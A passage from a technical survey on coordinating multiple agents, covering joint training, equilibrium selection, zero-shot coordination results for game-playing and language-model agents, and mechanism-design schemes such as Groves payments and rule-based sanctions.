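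The attempts used for comparison can come from decentralised agents or from a centralised team that shares all its information. Decentralised agents trained against a centralised team did poorly in most domains. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the information gap, since the centralised team may succeed in ways that the agents, like the rescuers who imitate a centre, can't reproduce from their local histories.

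Commercial systems are much larger than these two-agent experiments. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes Kimi K2.5, whose lead agent Moonshot trained to divide work among up to 100 sub-agents. Its successor, K2.6, coordinates up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. The lead agent collects the sub-agents' results and assigns new work, so these teams are partly centralised even at run time. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but neither company has said publicly whether it trains them to coordinate.

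### What the approach presupposes

Centralised training requires one party to hold all the agents' policies while it trains them. A company can train its own fleet of robots this way, but two competing companies whose robots share a warehouse would have to hand their policies to each other or to a third party.

The training also needs a simulator that matches the world closely enough. Suppose the penalty for splitting up is 10 and the simulator gives the rescuers signals that are right 80 per cent of the time. Following the signals earns 2.8 on average in the simulator, so the rescuers learn to follow them. If real signals are right only 60 per cent of the time, the same policies earn −2.8 on average, and the rescuers would have done better to agree on a door. A phone or a file system is easy to simulate accurately, but Liu and colleagues note that simulating environments that involve people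 is often difficult and costly.

Finally, the agents must work with the partners they trained with, or others that behave the same way. Agents from separately trained teams may have learned incompatible conventions, so a policy that is excellent within its own team can be useless in another.

### When the world changes after release

After training, each agent has a fixed rule that maps its local history to an action. If the world changes, the agents keep following these rules, and no central controller sees all their histories and can correct them.

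Suppose the rescuers trained with a penalty of 2 and learned to follow their signals. After their release, the penalty rises to 20. The signals don't reveal this, so the rescuers keep following them and are stuck at a local optimum. Both have to switch for the team to improve, because if only one rescuer finds out about the change and starts going to the same door every time, the team does even worse.

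This also makes software updates risky. If a company retrains both policies but updates the first rescuer a day before the second, the team will perform worse that day than if neither had been updated. The company can avoid this by sending both policies in advance and having the rescuers switch at an agreed time, provided their clocks match.

Designers can prepare for changes they foresee by varying them in the simulator. In the model, the size of the penalty then becomes part of the hidden state. If penalties of 2 and 20 are equally likely and the rescuers never learn which applies, they should follow their signals. This earns 2.48 on average, although it is the wrong choice when the penalty is 20. If both can see the penalty, they can learn one joint policy for each case. But if each receives only a private and unreliable hint, they may disagree about which case they are in, which creates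 another coordination problem.

The agents could also keep learning after release. Unless they can pool their data, each agent then learns separately, and learning is unstable because its partners are changing at the same time. A company can instead periodically collect the agents' records, correct its simulator and retrain the whole team, but between updates the agents still depend on what they learned before. Bhustali and colleagues warn that learned coordination may be brittle even without a major change, because agents can learn to rely on accidental regularities in their training environment that don't hold elsewhere.

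## Setting payoffs instead of policies when all agents share a goal

When two companies' robots share a warehouse, there may be nobody who can train them all together, but the warehouse's owner can still set the robots' rewards. A payoff designer like this leaves the agents, or their developers, to choose the policies.

| | Controller at run time | Central trainer | Payoff designer |
|---|---|---|---|
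| What it chooses | each joint action | one joint policy | the rewards, which define a game |
| What it must know | every agent's history so far | the model, or a simulator that matches it | the model, and how the agents respond to rewards |
| When it acts | at every step | before the agents act | before the agents choose their policies |
| What it can count on | the highest possible value, but only if all the information reaches it | the value of the joint policy it has picked | whatever the agents settle on |

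The trainer may not find the best joint policy, but it can evaluate the one it finds before releasing it. The payoff designer has only picked a game, which can have several outcomes even if every agent receives the same reward and that reward is exactly what the designer cares about.

### Why a stable joint policy can be a poor one

When all the agents share a reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, but as the example of the two pump operators showed, some equilibria are worse. Garrido-Merchán uses a small game to show that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. They earn 0 if both choose 0, K if both choose 1, and −P if they differ, where K and P are positive. If both choose 0, an agent that switches alone lowers the reward from 0 to −P, so "both 0" is an equilibrium. Its value is K below the optimum, and K has no upper limit.

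The two rescuers have the same problem. With a penalty of 10 for splitting up, they earn 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 if both follow their signals, which is the best they can do. If both always enter the same fixed door, they earn 0. If one rescuer alone switches to following its signal, it finds the victim more often but ends up at a different door from its partner half the time, so the team earns 3 − 10/2 = −2. Switching to either of the other two rules is worse still, so the fixed door is an equilibrium.

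Checking every pair of rules in this way gives all the equilibria in which neither rescuer randomises:

| Penalty | Equilibria, with their values |
|---|---|
| 2 | both follow their signals (5.36) |
| 10 | both follow their signals (2.8); both always go left (0); both always go right (0) |
| 20 | both always go left (0); both always go right (0); both follow their signals (−0.4); both go against their signals (−12.4) |

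The last equilibrium holds, absurd as it looks, because with a penalty of 20, staying together matters more than finding the victim. If the second rescuer goes against its signal, the first ends up at the same door 68 per cent of the time by also going against its own, 50 per cent of the time by always taking one door, and 32 per cent of the time by following its signal. The value of this equilibrium is −6 − 0.32p, so it falls without limit as the penalty p rises, while the best joint policy still earns 0.

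### Which equilibrium the agents reach

A trainer can install the best joint policy, but a payoff designer has to rely on how the agents adapt. Garrido-Merchán warns that noisy learners tend to end up at the safer equilibrium instead of the better one. In his example, the stag hunt, two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or settle for hares. The log-linear learning rule leads them to the hare equilibrium, worth 3, instead of the stag equilibrium, worth 4, with probability 0.99995.

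But the hunters have separate payoffs, since one who hunts hares can do well while the other gets nothing. With a shared reward, the same learning rule favours the best outcome. Under this rule, the agents take turns revising their policies, and each picks a policy with probability proportional to exp(V/τ), where V is the resulting value and τ is the amount of noise. In the long run, each joint policy also occurs with probability proportional to exp(V/τ). With a penalty of 10 and τ = 1, the rescuers would both follow their signals about 87 per cent of the time.

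Less noise improves the long-run odds but makes the wait much longer. With τ = 0.1, rescuers who both always go left would almost never leave this equilibrium, since each revision has only about a 1 in 500 million chance of switching a rescuer to following its signal. Other learning rules can get stuck even sooner, as in the Climb Game. All of this also assumes that the agents adapt to each other for a long time, but agents from different developers may have to work together without having had the chance to do so.

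### Removing a bad equilibrium by changing the payoffs

The designer could instead choose payoffs that leave only one equilibrium. If the penalty p is below 6, 3 − p/2 is positive, so a rescuer whose partner always takes the same door gains by following its signal. Following the signal is then the best reply to all four of the partner's rules, so no other equilibrium remains.

Suppose the true penalty is 10, but the designer sets the rescuers' payoffs as if it were 5. The rescuers then follow their signals, which is the joint policy the designer wanted. Their average payoff is 4.4, while the true value is 2.8. However, they care less about splitting up than the designer does, which can distort their other decisions.

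For example, suppose the first rescuer can call the second, each call reduces the reward by 4, and silence means "right". Calling only when the signal is "left" has a true value of 6 − 2 = 4, which is better than 2.8. But under the softened payoffs, the rescuers receive 4.4 without calling, so they do better not to call.

The designer also needs to know which equilibrium to keep. If the true penalty is 20, the softened payoffs make the rescuers follow their signals, which has a true value of −0.4, while choosing an agreed door has a value of 0. To avoid this, the designer has to work out the best joint policy first, which is the same hard computation a central trainer must do.

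Potential-based shaping adds bonuses without changing what the agents are ultimately rewarded for. An agent receives an extra γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) when its situation changes from x to x′, where Φ is a score that the designer assigns to each situation. Over a whole run the bonuses cancel out, apart from a starting term that no policy can affect. They can speed up learning, but Garrido-Merchán notes that if each agent's bonus depends only on its own information in this way, the game keeps its Nash equilibria, including the bad ones. Bonuses that depend on the other agents' actions usually change the equilibria.

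### Two conventions that are equally good

With a penalty of 20, "both always go left" and "both always go right" are equally good. If one developer picks left and the other picks right, each has chosen half of an optimal joint policy, but their rescuers always split up and earn −20. If each developer tosses a coin to choose, the team averages −10.

The designer could break the tie by adding 1 to the reward whenever both rescuers go left. "Both right" would still be an equilibrium, because a rescuer that switched to left on its own would cause a split. The bonus therefore helps only if each developer looks for the best joint policy and expects the other to do the same.

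Developers who can't agree on a door get a better result if their rescuers follow the signals. With a partner that is equally likely to always go left or always go right, following the signal gives an average payoff of −7, compared with −10 for always choosing the same door. If both developers reason this way, the team's payoff is −0.4.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced a training method that builds in this kind of caution. It randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the problem for one of the agents, which here means swapping left and right. Half the time, a rescuer that always goes left is then paired with a partner that always goes right, and the pair averages −10. Following the signal is the same rule under either labelling, so it still earns −0.4, the better score. The designers must know in advance which parts are interchangeable.

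### Pairing agents that trained separately

Researchers test for incompatible conventions by cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the score of two joint policies π and ρ as

XP(π, ρ) = ½ [V(π₁, ρ₂) + V(ρ₁, π₂)].

The self-play score is V(π), the value when an agent plays with its training partner. Two teams of rescuers with opposite door conventions would each score 0 in self-play and −20 in cross-play. Zero-shot coordination is the goal of doing well with partners an agent has never encountered before.

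Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Agents that train together easily develop private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play its leftmost card.

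Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, compared several training methods on the two-player game:

| Training method | With its training partner | With an agent from another run | With bots trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 |
| IPPO with a bonus for randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 |

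All three methods score almost equally well when agents play with their training partners. IPPO loses more than a third of its score when its agents play with agents from another run. The bonus for randomness, which rewards agents for keeping their action probabilities spread out, almost eliminates this loss. But agents trained with the bonus do even worse than ordinary IPPO agents when paired with the bots trained on human games, so their conventions are consistent across runs but still unfamiliar to human players. Off-belief learning discourages private codes by making agents interpret their partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy.

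Relabelling doesn't remove every arbitrary convention either. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained with Other-Play scored 23.98 in three-player Hanabi with their training partners, but 17.36 with agents from other runs.

Agents from different runs of one program may be more alike than agents from different companies. To test this, Wolski and colleagues made 22 versions of Other-Play with different networks and settings, and trained each one eight times on the cooperative card game Yokai. They discarded 11 versions that did poorly even in self-play. Among the rest, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This suggests that, at least in this game, small differences in code matter little once developers have agreed on a method, but the experiment did not test what happens when developers choose different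 methods.

### Language models that share a reward

A language model can read a game's rules and payoffs and choose a policy without any joint training, which is close to the situation that a payoff designer faces. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this in November 2026 on nine small games. One of them, Cat & Dog, has two players, Alice and Bob, who share all rewards. Alice sees whether there is a cat or a dog on her side of a wall, with equal probability. She can then do one of four things:

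- turn on a light that Bob can see, for free
- leave the light off, also for free
- remove the wall, which costs 5 and lets Bob see the animal
- end the game, for a reward of 1.

If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, which scores 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or stop, which scores 0.5. The conventions "light on means cat" and "light on means dog" each score 10 for players who have agreed on which one to use. Strangers, who have no such agreement, do better to remove the wall, which loses 5 points but guarantees the 10 for a correct guess, for a total of 5.

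In the main test, five models each wrote six programs, each containing a policy for both roles. The prompt explained cross-play and told the models to aim for a high cross-play score. The table shows the average rewards.

| Model | Both roles from one program | Same model, separate programs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
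| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Most of the programs used the light. Gemini's programs all matched one another, but not those of the other models. (The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so one mismatch makes a large difference.) Many programs paired the animals with the light settings in supposedly alphabetical order, but that order varied between programs. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so that "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order would be unreliable anyway, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

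The models also did badly when they chose each move directly instead of writing a program. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of games when told that its partner was an identical copy, compared with about 75 per cent before. It turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to work out which animal it was.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models a shared set of written principles, which told them to reject any policy that relied on an arbitrary convention or role. When programs written by different models played together, their average reward rose from −0.51 to 4.46, close to the 5 that the safe option earns. But the same principles can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, players can establish a code in the early rounds and use it later. When GPT-5.2 chose each move and played with a copy of itself, it averaged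 82.71 without the principles but only 50 with them, because it took the safe option every time.

Another game tested whether a small bonus can break a tie. Players had to pick the same lever. One lever had a reward of 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another had a big red arrow next to it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. A payoff designer who adds a small bonus for "both left" therefore can't assume that all the agents will let it decide their choice. But with the shared principles, the models consistently chose the lever with the 1.01 reward.

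### Newer models with time to test their policies

Chirra and colleagues got much better results from newer models later the same month. Each model had up to two hours to write a policy as a program, test it in self-play and revise it, aiming to do well with unseen partners. Separate runs had differently worded instructions and no access to each other's work. The table compares one of the models with ordinary self-play training. In Overcooked V2, the players are cooks who share a kitchen.

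| Game | Self-play training: own partner | Other run | Claude Fable 5.1: own partner | Other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, simple demonstration kitchen | 172 | 36 | 200 | 196 |
| Overcooked V2, simple kitchen where cooks must form a convention during play | 145 | −81 | 174 | 172 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | 7.5 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Hanabi, two players | 24.53 | 15.63 | 20.55 | 19.50 |

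Policies by different models also worked well together. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, they beat the best earlier cross-play scores, which came from pairs trained by the same method. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models scored higher, but their scores dropped more with partners from other runs. A payoff designer who rewards each developer for how well its own agents do together may therefore make those agents worse partners for everyone else's.

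These results don't show that more capable models coordinate well in general. The study didn't include the game Cat & Dog. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the same models, still used the light in that game about nine times out of ten when it chose each move directly. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74 per cent of the time with high reasoning effort and never with low effort. The models were also trained on much of the same text, which may give them shared conventions that two separately trained robots would lack. Memorised solutions are unlikely to fully explain the results, though, since GPT-6 Astra outperformed every earlier method in the six standard Overcooked V2 kitchens but couldn't name any of them.

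Written conventions also helped. One Hanabi bot follows conventions that human players have published. Claude Fable 5.1's policies scored 14.87 with this bot without the conventions, and 20.25 when the model had read them. The bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself.

### Developers who agree on what is best

Jesse Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020) applies similar reasoning to the developers. Clifton describes a "learning game" in which each developer's move is to release an agent with a particular learning algorithm. The developers may have different goals, but suppose they agree on a welfare function, which measures how good an outcome is overall. They want their agents to maximise it, and they want an equilibrium, in which no developer gains by releasing a different agent. Clifton argues that two problems remain.

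The equilibrium selection problem is that many combinations of agents may maximise the same welfare function. Two developers can each train agents that behave well among themselves but get a disastrous result when the two groups meet, as with the rescuers who learned different doors. Testing each developer's agents in isolation is therefore not enough.

The prior selection problem arises when agents start with different beliefs. Clifton's example is a threat between agents whose interests conflict. Suppose the target loses 4 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out, so it gives in only if it thinks the threat is more than 40 per cent likely to be real. If the threatener thinks the target's estimate is 60 per cent when it is really 20, it may commit itself to the threat and have to carry it out when the target refuses. If they had shared an estimate, the threatener would have foreseen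 the refusal.

Different beliefs can also hurt agents with the same goal. Suppose the penalty for splitting up is 10, and both developers have agreed to use the best joint policy and to choose the left door if a fixed door is best. One developer believes the signals are correct 80 per cent of the time, so its rescuer follows them. The other believes they are correct 60 per cent of the time, so its rescuer always goes left.

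| True accuracy of the signals | Both follow their signals | Both always go left | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 | 0 | −2 |
| 60% | −2.8 | 0 | −4 |

Whichever developer is right, the team would do better if both used the same belief, even the wrong one.

Clifton suggests three remedies. The developers could build a single agent together, agree on the full set of agents that each will release, or agree only on procedures for choosing an equilibrium and a common prior when the stakes are high. One such procedure would be a fixed formula that turns the data all the agents have seen into a shared estimate. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs might fail when their interests conflict, because an agent could gain by misreporting, but agents with a shared reward have no motive to do so.

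Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, replied that both problems are cases of the more general problem of not knowing who your partner is. Outcomes should be fairly good if even one agent knows the other's policy. The rescuer example supports this for conventions, since a rescuer that knows its partner always goes right can go right too. Shah also doubted that the language of priors and equilibria helps, because it encourages solutions that depend on perfectly rational agents. He added that complete beliefs are circular, since if A has one about B and B has one about A, then A's belief includes a belief about itself.

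Michael Dennis answered that game theorists avoid the circularity by giving all agents beliefs over one common set of possible worlds, where each world includes what every agent remembers. The agents then have to agree on what is possible, though not on how likely it is. Clifton accepted that a common prior ends the regress, but replied that somebody still has to choose the prior.

Shah's other objection was that developers who could coordinate completely would release one agent instead of two. Dennis thought developers might agree on some things but not on everything their agents would encounter. He also saw advantages in having many agents, such as avoiding a single point of failure. In a Dec-POMDP, a jointly built agent would still have to act from separate places, based on separate observations.

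## Setting payoffs for agents with interests of their own

Suppose each company in the shared warehouse cares only about its own profit, and a fast lift can carry only one robot at a time. The owner wants the more urgent load to go first, but only the companies know how urgent their loads are. If the owner asks, both will say their loads are very urgent. Agents with a shared reward gain nothing by misleading a centre that works for the whole team, but agents with their own aims may, so a payoff designer must give them a reason to report what they know and to act as asked when nobody can check.

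Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to choose rules so that agents with private information and their own aims bring about a desired result. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, divides this task into adverse selection, the problem of getting people to share information honestly, and moral hazard, the problem of getting them to carry out actions that others can't easily monitor. A plan is incentive compatible if honesty and obedience are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying or disobeying if everyone else is honest and obedient.

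Lying can earn an agent more than honesty. In Myerson's example, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only their own value. A mediator could ask for both values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, set a price halfway between them. But a seller with a value of $0 would then lie, because an honest seller gets $10 or $50, for an average profit of $30, while one who claims $80 sells only half the time but gets $90, for an average of $45.

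To make honesty an equilibrium, the mediator has to cancel some trades that would benefit both sides. Among plans that treat the two people alike, the one that allows the most trade has the mediator cancel a sixth of the deals in which only one side is eager to trade, and give the eager side a profit of $20 in the rest. An eager seller then expects $33.33 whether they lie or tell the truth. Overall, the seller keeps the object one time in twelve when a sale would have benefited both.

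### Paying each agent for what the others gain

Groves looked for pay rules that would make the managers of an organisation's units behave like a team. He compared three schemes:

| Scheme | What a manager receives | What the head must know |
|---|---|---|
| Paid worker | a wage for the right decisions, otherwise nothing | what everyone did and what they should have done |
| Profit-sharing | a fixed sum plus a share of the total payoff | the total payoff |
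| Own profit | the unit's own profit plus a payment based on the other units' expected profits | the managers' reports, and how to predict profits from them |

Profit-sharing turns the organisation into a team with a common reward, so it can get stuck at a poor equilibrium, as in the previous section. It also makes every manager pay for one manager's bad decision. The own-profit scheme avoids this, because the payment to manager i depends on what the head expects the other units to earn:

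Cᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ E[vⱼ | reports] − Aᵢ.

Here vⱼ is unit j's profit if everyone follows the plan that is best given the reports, and Aᵢ is a fixed charge. Manager i's own profit plus Cᵢ equals the expected profit of all the units, less the charge. A false report that makes the organisation worse off therefore makes the liar worse off by the same amount.

Suppose the lift is worth 10 or 4 to company A and 7 or 1 to company B, with all four combinations equally likely. The owner gives the lift to the company that reports the higher value, and pays each company what the other gains according to the other's report.

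| Value to A | Value to B | Who gets the lift | Payment to A | Payment to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | A | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | A | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | B | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | A | 0 | 4 |

In the third row, A could claim a value of 10 and win the lift, but it would get a lift worth 4 instead of a payment of 7. The companies also have good reason to use the lift well, because they keep their own profits and the payments don't depend on how they use it.

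The owner pays 7.75 on average, as much as the lift earns. With n agents, such payments add up to n − 1 times the group's total profit. The owner can recover the money with fixed charges, here 1.75 for A and 6 for B. Both companies still expect to gain from taking part, whichever value they have. But to set these charges, the owner must know how likely each value is, and it breaks even only on average, losing 2.25 whenever the lift is worth 10 to A.

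The scheme is also open to collusion. If the lift is worth 10 to A, A can report 100 without losing anything, and B then receives 100. The two companies could agree to do this and split the money.

A related scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges agents for the losses they impose on others. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) applies it to an MDP. Each agent pays the difference between the most the others could have earned under any policy and what the others earn under the policy that is best for the whole group. In the first row of the table, A would pay 7, because B would otherwise have had the lift. The owner no longer has to pay the companies, but has to solve one planning problem for the whole group and another for each agent, with that agent's earnings left out.

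Groves's proof assumes that a unit's profit depends only on its own manager's decisions and the head's, and that one manager's private information is independent of another's. Neither condition holds for the two rescuers. Their reward depends on both doors, and their signals are correlated because both are evidence about the same victim. Profit-sharing would still make their best joint policy an equilibrium, though possibly one of several.

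### Why a centre can copy any decentralised scheme

If communication is unrestricted, no market or bargaining procedure can achieve something that a central mediator could not. This follows from the revelation principle, which several economists found independently in the 1970s. For any equilibrium of any set of rules, there is an equivalent plan in which the agents report honestly to a trusted mediator and obey its recommendations.

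In the plan Myerson's proof constructs, the mediator collects everyone's private information and works out what each agent would have reported under the original rules, including any lies. It then works out what those rules would have told each agent to do, and recommends what the agent would actually have done in response. An agent who gained by lying to this mediator could also have gained by changing its strategy under the original rules, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

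A designer with a mediator can therefore limit the search to honest plans. This makes it much simpler, but agents must report everything relevant before anyone acts and receive their instructions in time. In a Dec-POMDP, agents make new observations at every step and can't pass them on. A rescue company can tell a centre about its equipment and costs beforehand, but its rescuer can't report a signal that it receives only at the building. The centre can recommend, at most, a local policy in advance that covers every signal the rescuer might get.

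*Mechanism Design with Limited Communication* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2008) studies a milder restriction. A principal needs inputs from two suppliers, each of which privately knows its own unit cost. Because messages take time to read and write, the suppliers cannot exchange enough of them before the deadline to convey an exact cost.

The principal still loses nothing by writing both suppliers' contracts centrally, since it can copy any contract that one supplier would have offered the other. But it should let the suppliers decide how much to produce. If a supplier can send only one yes-or-no message, for example, a principal who relies on that message can set only two production targets, whereas the supplier can adjust its output to its exact cost.

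In this model, the designer can also separate the incentive problem from the communication problem by replacing each supplier's unit cost θ with a "virtual cost".

v(θ) = θ + F(θ) ÷ f(θ),

where F(θ) is the probability that the cost is at most θ and f is the probability density. The second term reflects the extra profit that the principal must leave to low-cost suppliers so that they don't claim to have high costs. If costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the virtual cost is 2θ. The designer then solves an ordinary team problem of the kind that Marschak and Radner studied, with every cost doubled. This result assumes that the suppliers' costs are independent, that they don't collude, and that the principal can check outputs and messages afterwards.

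### Taxis that lose contact

*Partially-Synchronized DEC-MDPs in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Seuken, Cavallo and Parkes, 2008) combines payments with decentralised planning. Its example is a taxi company whose self-interested drivers know their own locations and choose their own routes. The dispatcher assigns customers and can communicate with a taxi only when it is outside a tunnel and its radio works.

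At each step:

1. Every taxi in contact reports its local state.
2. The dispatcher computes the best plan from each taxi's latest report and the time since that report.
3. It sends each taxi in contact a local policy, which says what to do now and what to do in every situation that might arise if contact is lost. Seuken and colleagues call these "emergency policies".
4. It pays each taxi the rewards that it expects the others to earn in that step.

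Suppose a passenger will pay 30 for a trip to the airport. The trip would cost the first taxi 10 and the second 4. If the first taxi pretends to be closer, it gets the job and earns 20. If it is honest, the second taxi gets the job and earns 26, and the dispatcher pays the first taxi 26.

A taxi in a tunnel can't receive payments, so the dispatcher adds them up and pays the total when the taxi returns, corrected for the delay. If each payment is 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the taxi was out of contact for two steps, it receives 10 ÷ 0.81 + 10 ÷ 0.9 + 10, or about 33.5. The scheme has to ensure that taxis eventually pay what they owe, because otherwise a driver in debt could stay out of contact for ever.

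The drivers also have a reason to obey the emergency policies. Each taxi's own reward plus its payments equals the group's expected reward, so a driver can gain by disobeying only if that improves the group's plan. Disobeying cannot improve the plan, because the dispatcher already chose the best one for what it knew, and that plan covered every situation the driver might encounter in the tunnel.

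This requires the taxis' problems to be almost separate. A taxi's movements and rewards can depend on the dispatcher's decisions but not on the other taxis, and out of contact they can't depend on the dispatcher either. The same restriction makes planning much easier than in a general Dec-POMDP. These results are for a fixed number of agents:

| Horizon | Limit on time out of contact | Complexity |
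|---|---|---|
| Finite | none | NP-complete |
| Finite | fixed in advance | P-complete |
| Infinite | none | undecidable |
| Infinite | part of the problem's input | NP-complete |
| Infinite | fixed in advance | P-complete |

Seuken and colleagues show with a counter-example why the incentives fail without this separation. Suppose the second agent can choose action a, which earns it 1 and the first agent 10, or action b, which earns it 2 and the first agent nothing. The best plan uses a, so the centre expects the first agent to earn 10 and pays the second agent 10. But the second agent receives this payment whatever it does, so it chooses b and gets 12 instead of 11. If the payment depended on the first agent's actual reward, the second would get 11 for a and only 2 for b, but the centre would have to find out what that reward was.

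Each rescuer's reward depends on the other's choice in this way, so the taxi scheme doesn't apply directly to their problem.

### Can prices bypass the complexity of Dec-POMDPs?

In *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, Grassi (2025) proposed coordinating AI agents with prices and claimed that this bypasses the combinatorial complexity of Dec-POMDPs. The computation in each round grows linearly with the number of agents. A November 2026 revision limits the claim to system losses that are known and differentiable, so it excludes most of what makes Dec-POMDPs hard.

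In Grassi's scheme, each agent i chooses a number xᵢ. A planner knows how the numbers combine into a system loss L, but not the agents' private costs. It sends each agent the price −∂L/∂xᵢ, the rate at which increasing xᵢ would reduce the loss. The agent subtracts its own marginal cost from this price and adjusts xᵢ based on the result.

For example, suppose two agents' outputs should add up to 10, the system loss is (x₁ + x₂ − 10)², and only the first agent has a cost, x₁². If both start at 4, the price is 4 for each. The first agent's marginal cost is 8, which is above the price, so it produces less. The second has no cost, so it produces more. With small enough steps, their outputs approach the optimum of 0 and 10.

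This works because the global loss, including the private costs, is strictly convex. It has a single lowest point and no other place where the agents could get stuck. The rescuers' problem isn't like that. Their choice between two doors has no gradient, though one can create a gradient by letting them randomise. Suppose the penalty for splitting up is 10, and the rescuers follow their signals with probabilities x and y and otherwise go left. The expected reward is then

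V = 6.8xy − 2x − 2y.

The gradient for the first rescuer is 6.8y − 2, which is negative when y is below about 0.29. If both rescuers start with a probability of 0.2, the gradients lead them to always go left, for a reward of 0. If they start at 0.5, the gradients lead them to follow their signals, for a reward of 2.8. The prices are correct in both cases, but they reflect only the effects of small changes.

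The scheme's assumptions also remove the problem of scattered information. An agent's private cost matters only to that agent, and the planner can see everyone's current actions and send new prices before the agents make a final choice, so no agent needs to guess what another has just observed. The agents could instead adjust entire local policies before they start acting, but each would then have to choose an action for every local history. The work can therefore grow exponentially with the horizon, even if it grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

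Grassi's method is therefore a reasonable way to coordinate agents with private costs in smooth, convex problems, but it doesn't solve general Dec-POMDPs. As the complexity results showed, incentives can't remove their worst-case complexity. The method also doesn't guarantee budget balance, so the planner may have to add money.

### Learning which payoffs to set

A designer who has no formula for good payoffs can try to learn them. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) uses two neural networks to do this. The first takes a description of a game and outputs changes to the payoffs. The second, trained beforehand, predicts the equilibrium that the players will reach. Training measures how good the predicted equilibrium is for the designer and uses gradients through the second network to improve the first.

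In one illustration, a father wants his two children, Alice and Bob, to set up a Christmas tree. Helping takes effort. If only one helps, the tree is equally likely to be set up properly or to burn down. The father sees only what happens to the tree, so he can promise rewards based on that but not on who helped.

The method uses correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a joint action at random and privately tells each player its part, and no player gains by doing something else. A game usually has many such equilibria. Thoma and colleagues allow players a small gain of up to 0.01 from deviating and select the equilibrium with the most evenly spread probabilities. This equilibrium is unique and almost always changes smoothly with the payoffs. Nash equilibria can appear or vanish when the payoffs change, which makes them unsuitable for computing gradients.

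The method was tested on three tasks: writing contracts for agents whose actions are hidden, taxing players who choose machines for their jobs, and designing a game with a given equilibrium. The table compares the results under the predicted equilibria with those under equilibria from a conventional solver.

| Result | Predicted equilibrium | Solver's equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts: average gain for the employer | 0.25 | 0.05 |
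| Contracts: employer no worse off than without one | 79% | 52% |
| Scheduling: average cut in the busiest machine's running time | 0.339 | 0.096 |
| Scheduling: running time no longer than without taxes | 88% | 57% |
| Target equilibrium: distance from the target (0.400 for a uniform guess) | 0.056 | 0.175 |

The payoffs still help on average, but much less than the second network predicts, and almost half the contracts leave the employer worse off than having no contract. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the first network learned to exploit errors in the second. They suggest continuing to train the second network on the games that the first produces. A search for the best payoffs tends to find ones whose effects the designer has overestimated, so someone designing payoffs for real agents faces the same danger, but has no solver with which to detect it.

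The games are also small, with two players and at most 16 actions each, or 256 joint actions. The three-step tiger problem, written as such a game, would have about 4.8 million joint actions, one for each pair of policy trees, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of joint actions.

### Public rules and fines

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing AI agents with public rules that don't depend on how the agents work inside. A "governance graph" lists an agent's possible standings, such as active, fined or suspended, and the events that move it from one to another. One program monitors the agents' actions and messages, and another imposes the sanctions. In the simplest version, an agent that breaks a rule loses some of its capabilities for a fixed time.

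Setting payoffs has two practical advantages over central training. The warehouse owner needs no access to the robots' networks, so one set of rules can cover robots from competing companies that would not share their policies. The owner can also change the rules after the robots are released. If collisions become more costly, the owner can raise the fine that day, while a central trainer would have to retrain and update every robot. However, a robot with a fixed policy will behave as before until its developer retrains it.

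Pierucci and colleagues formally require the sanction to exceed the most that any agent could gain by departing from the desired joint action. This makes the joint action a Nash equilibrium. They also say that compliance becomes each agent's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever the others do, but the condition doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the penalty for splitting up is 20 and the designer wants both rescuers to go left. A fine of 1 for going right satisfies the condition but, like the small bonus for "both left" in the previous section, leaves "both right" as an equilibrium. The fine would have to exceed 20 to remove that equilibrium.

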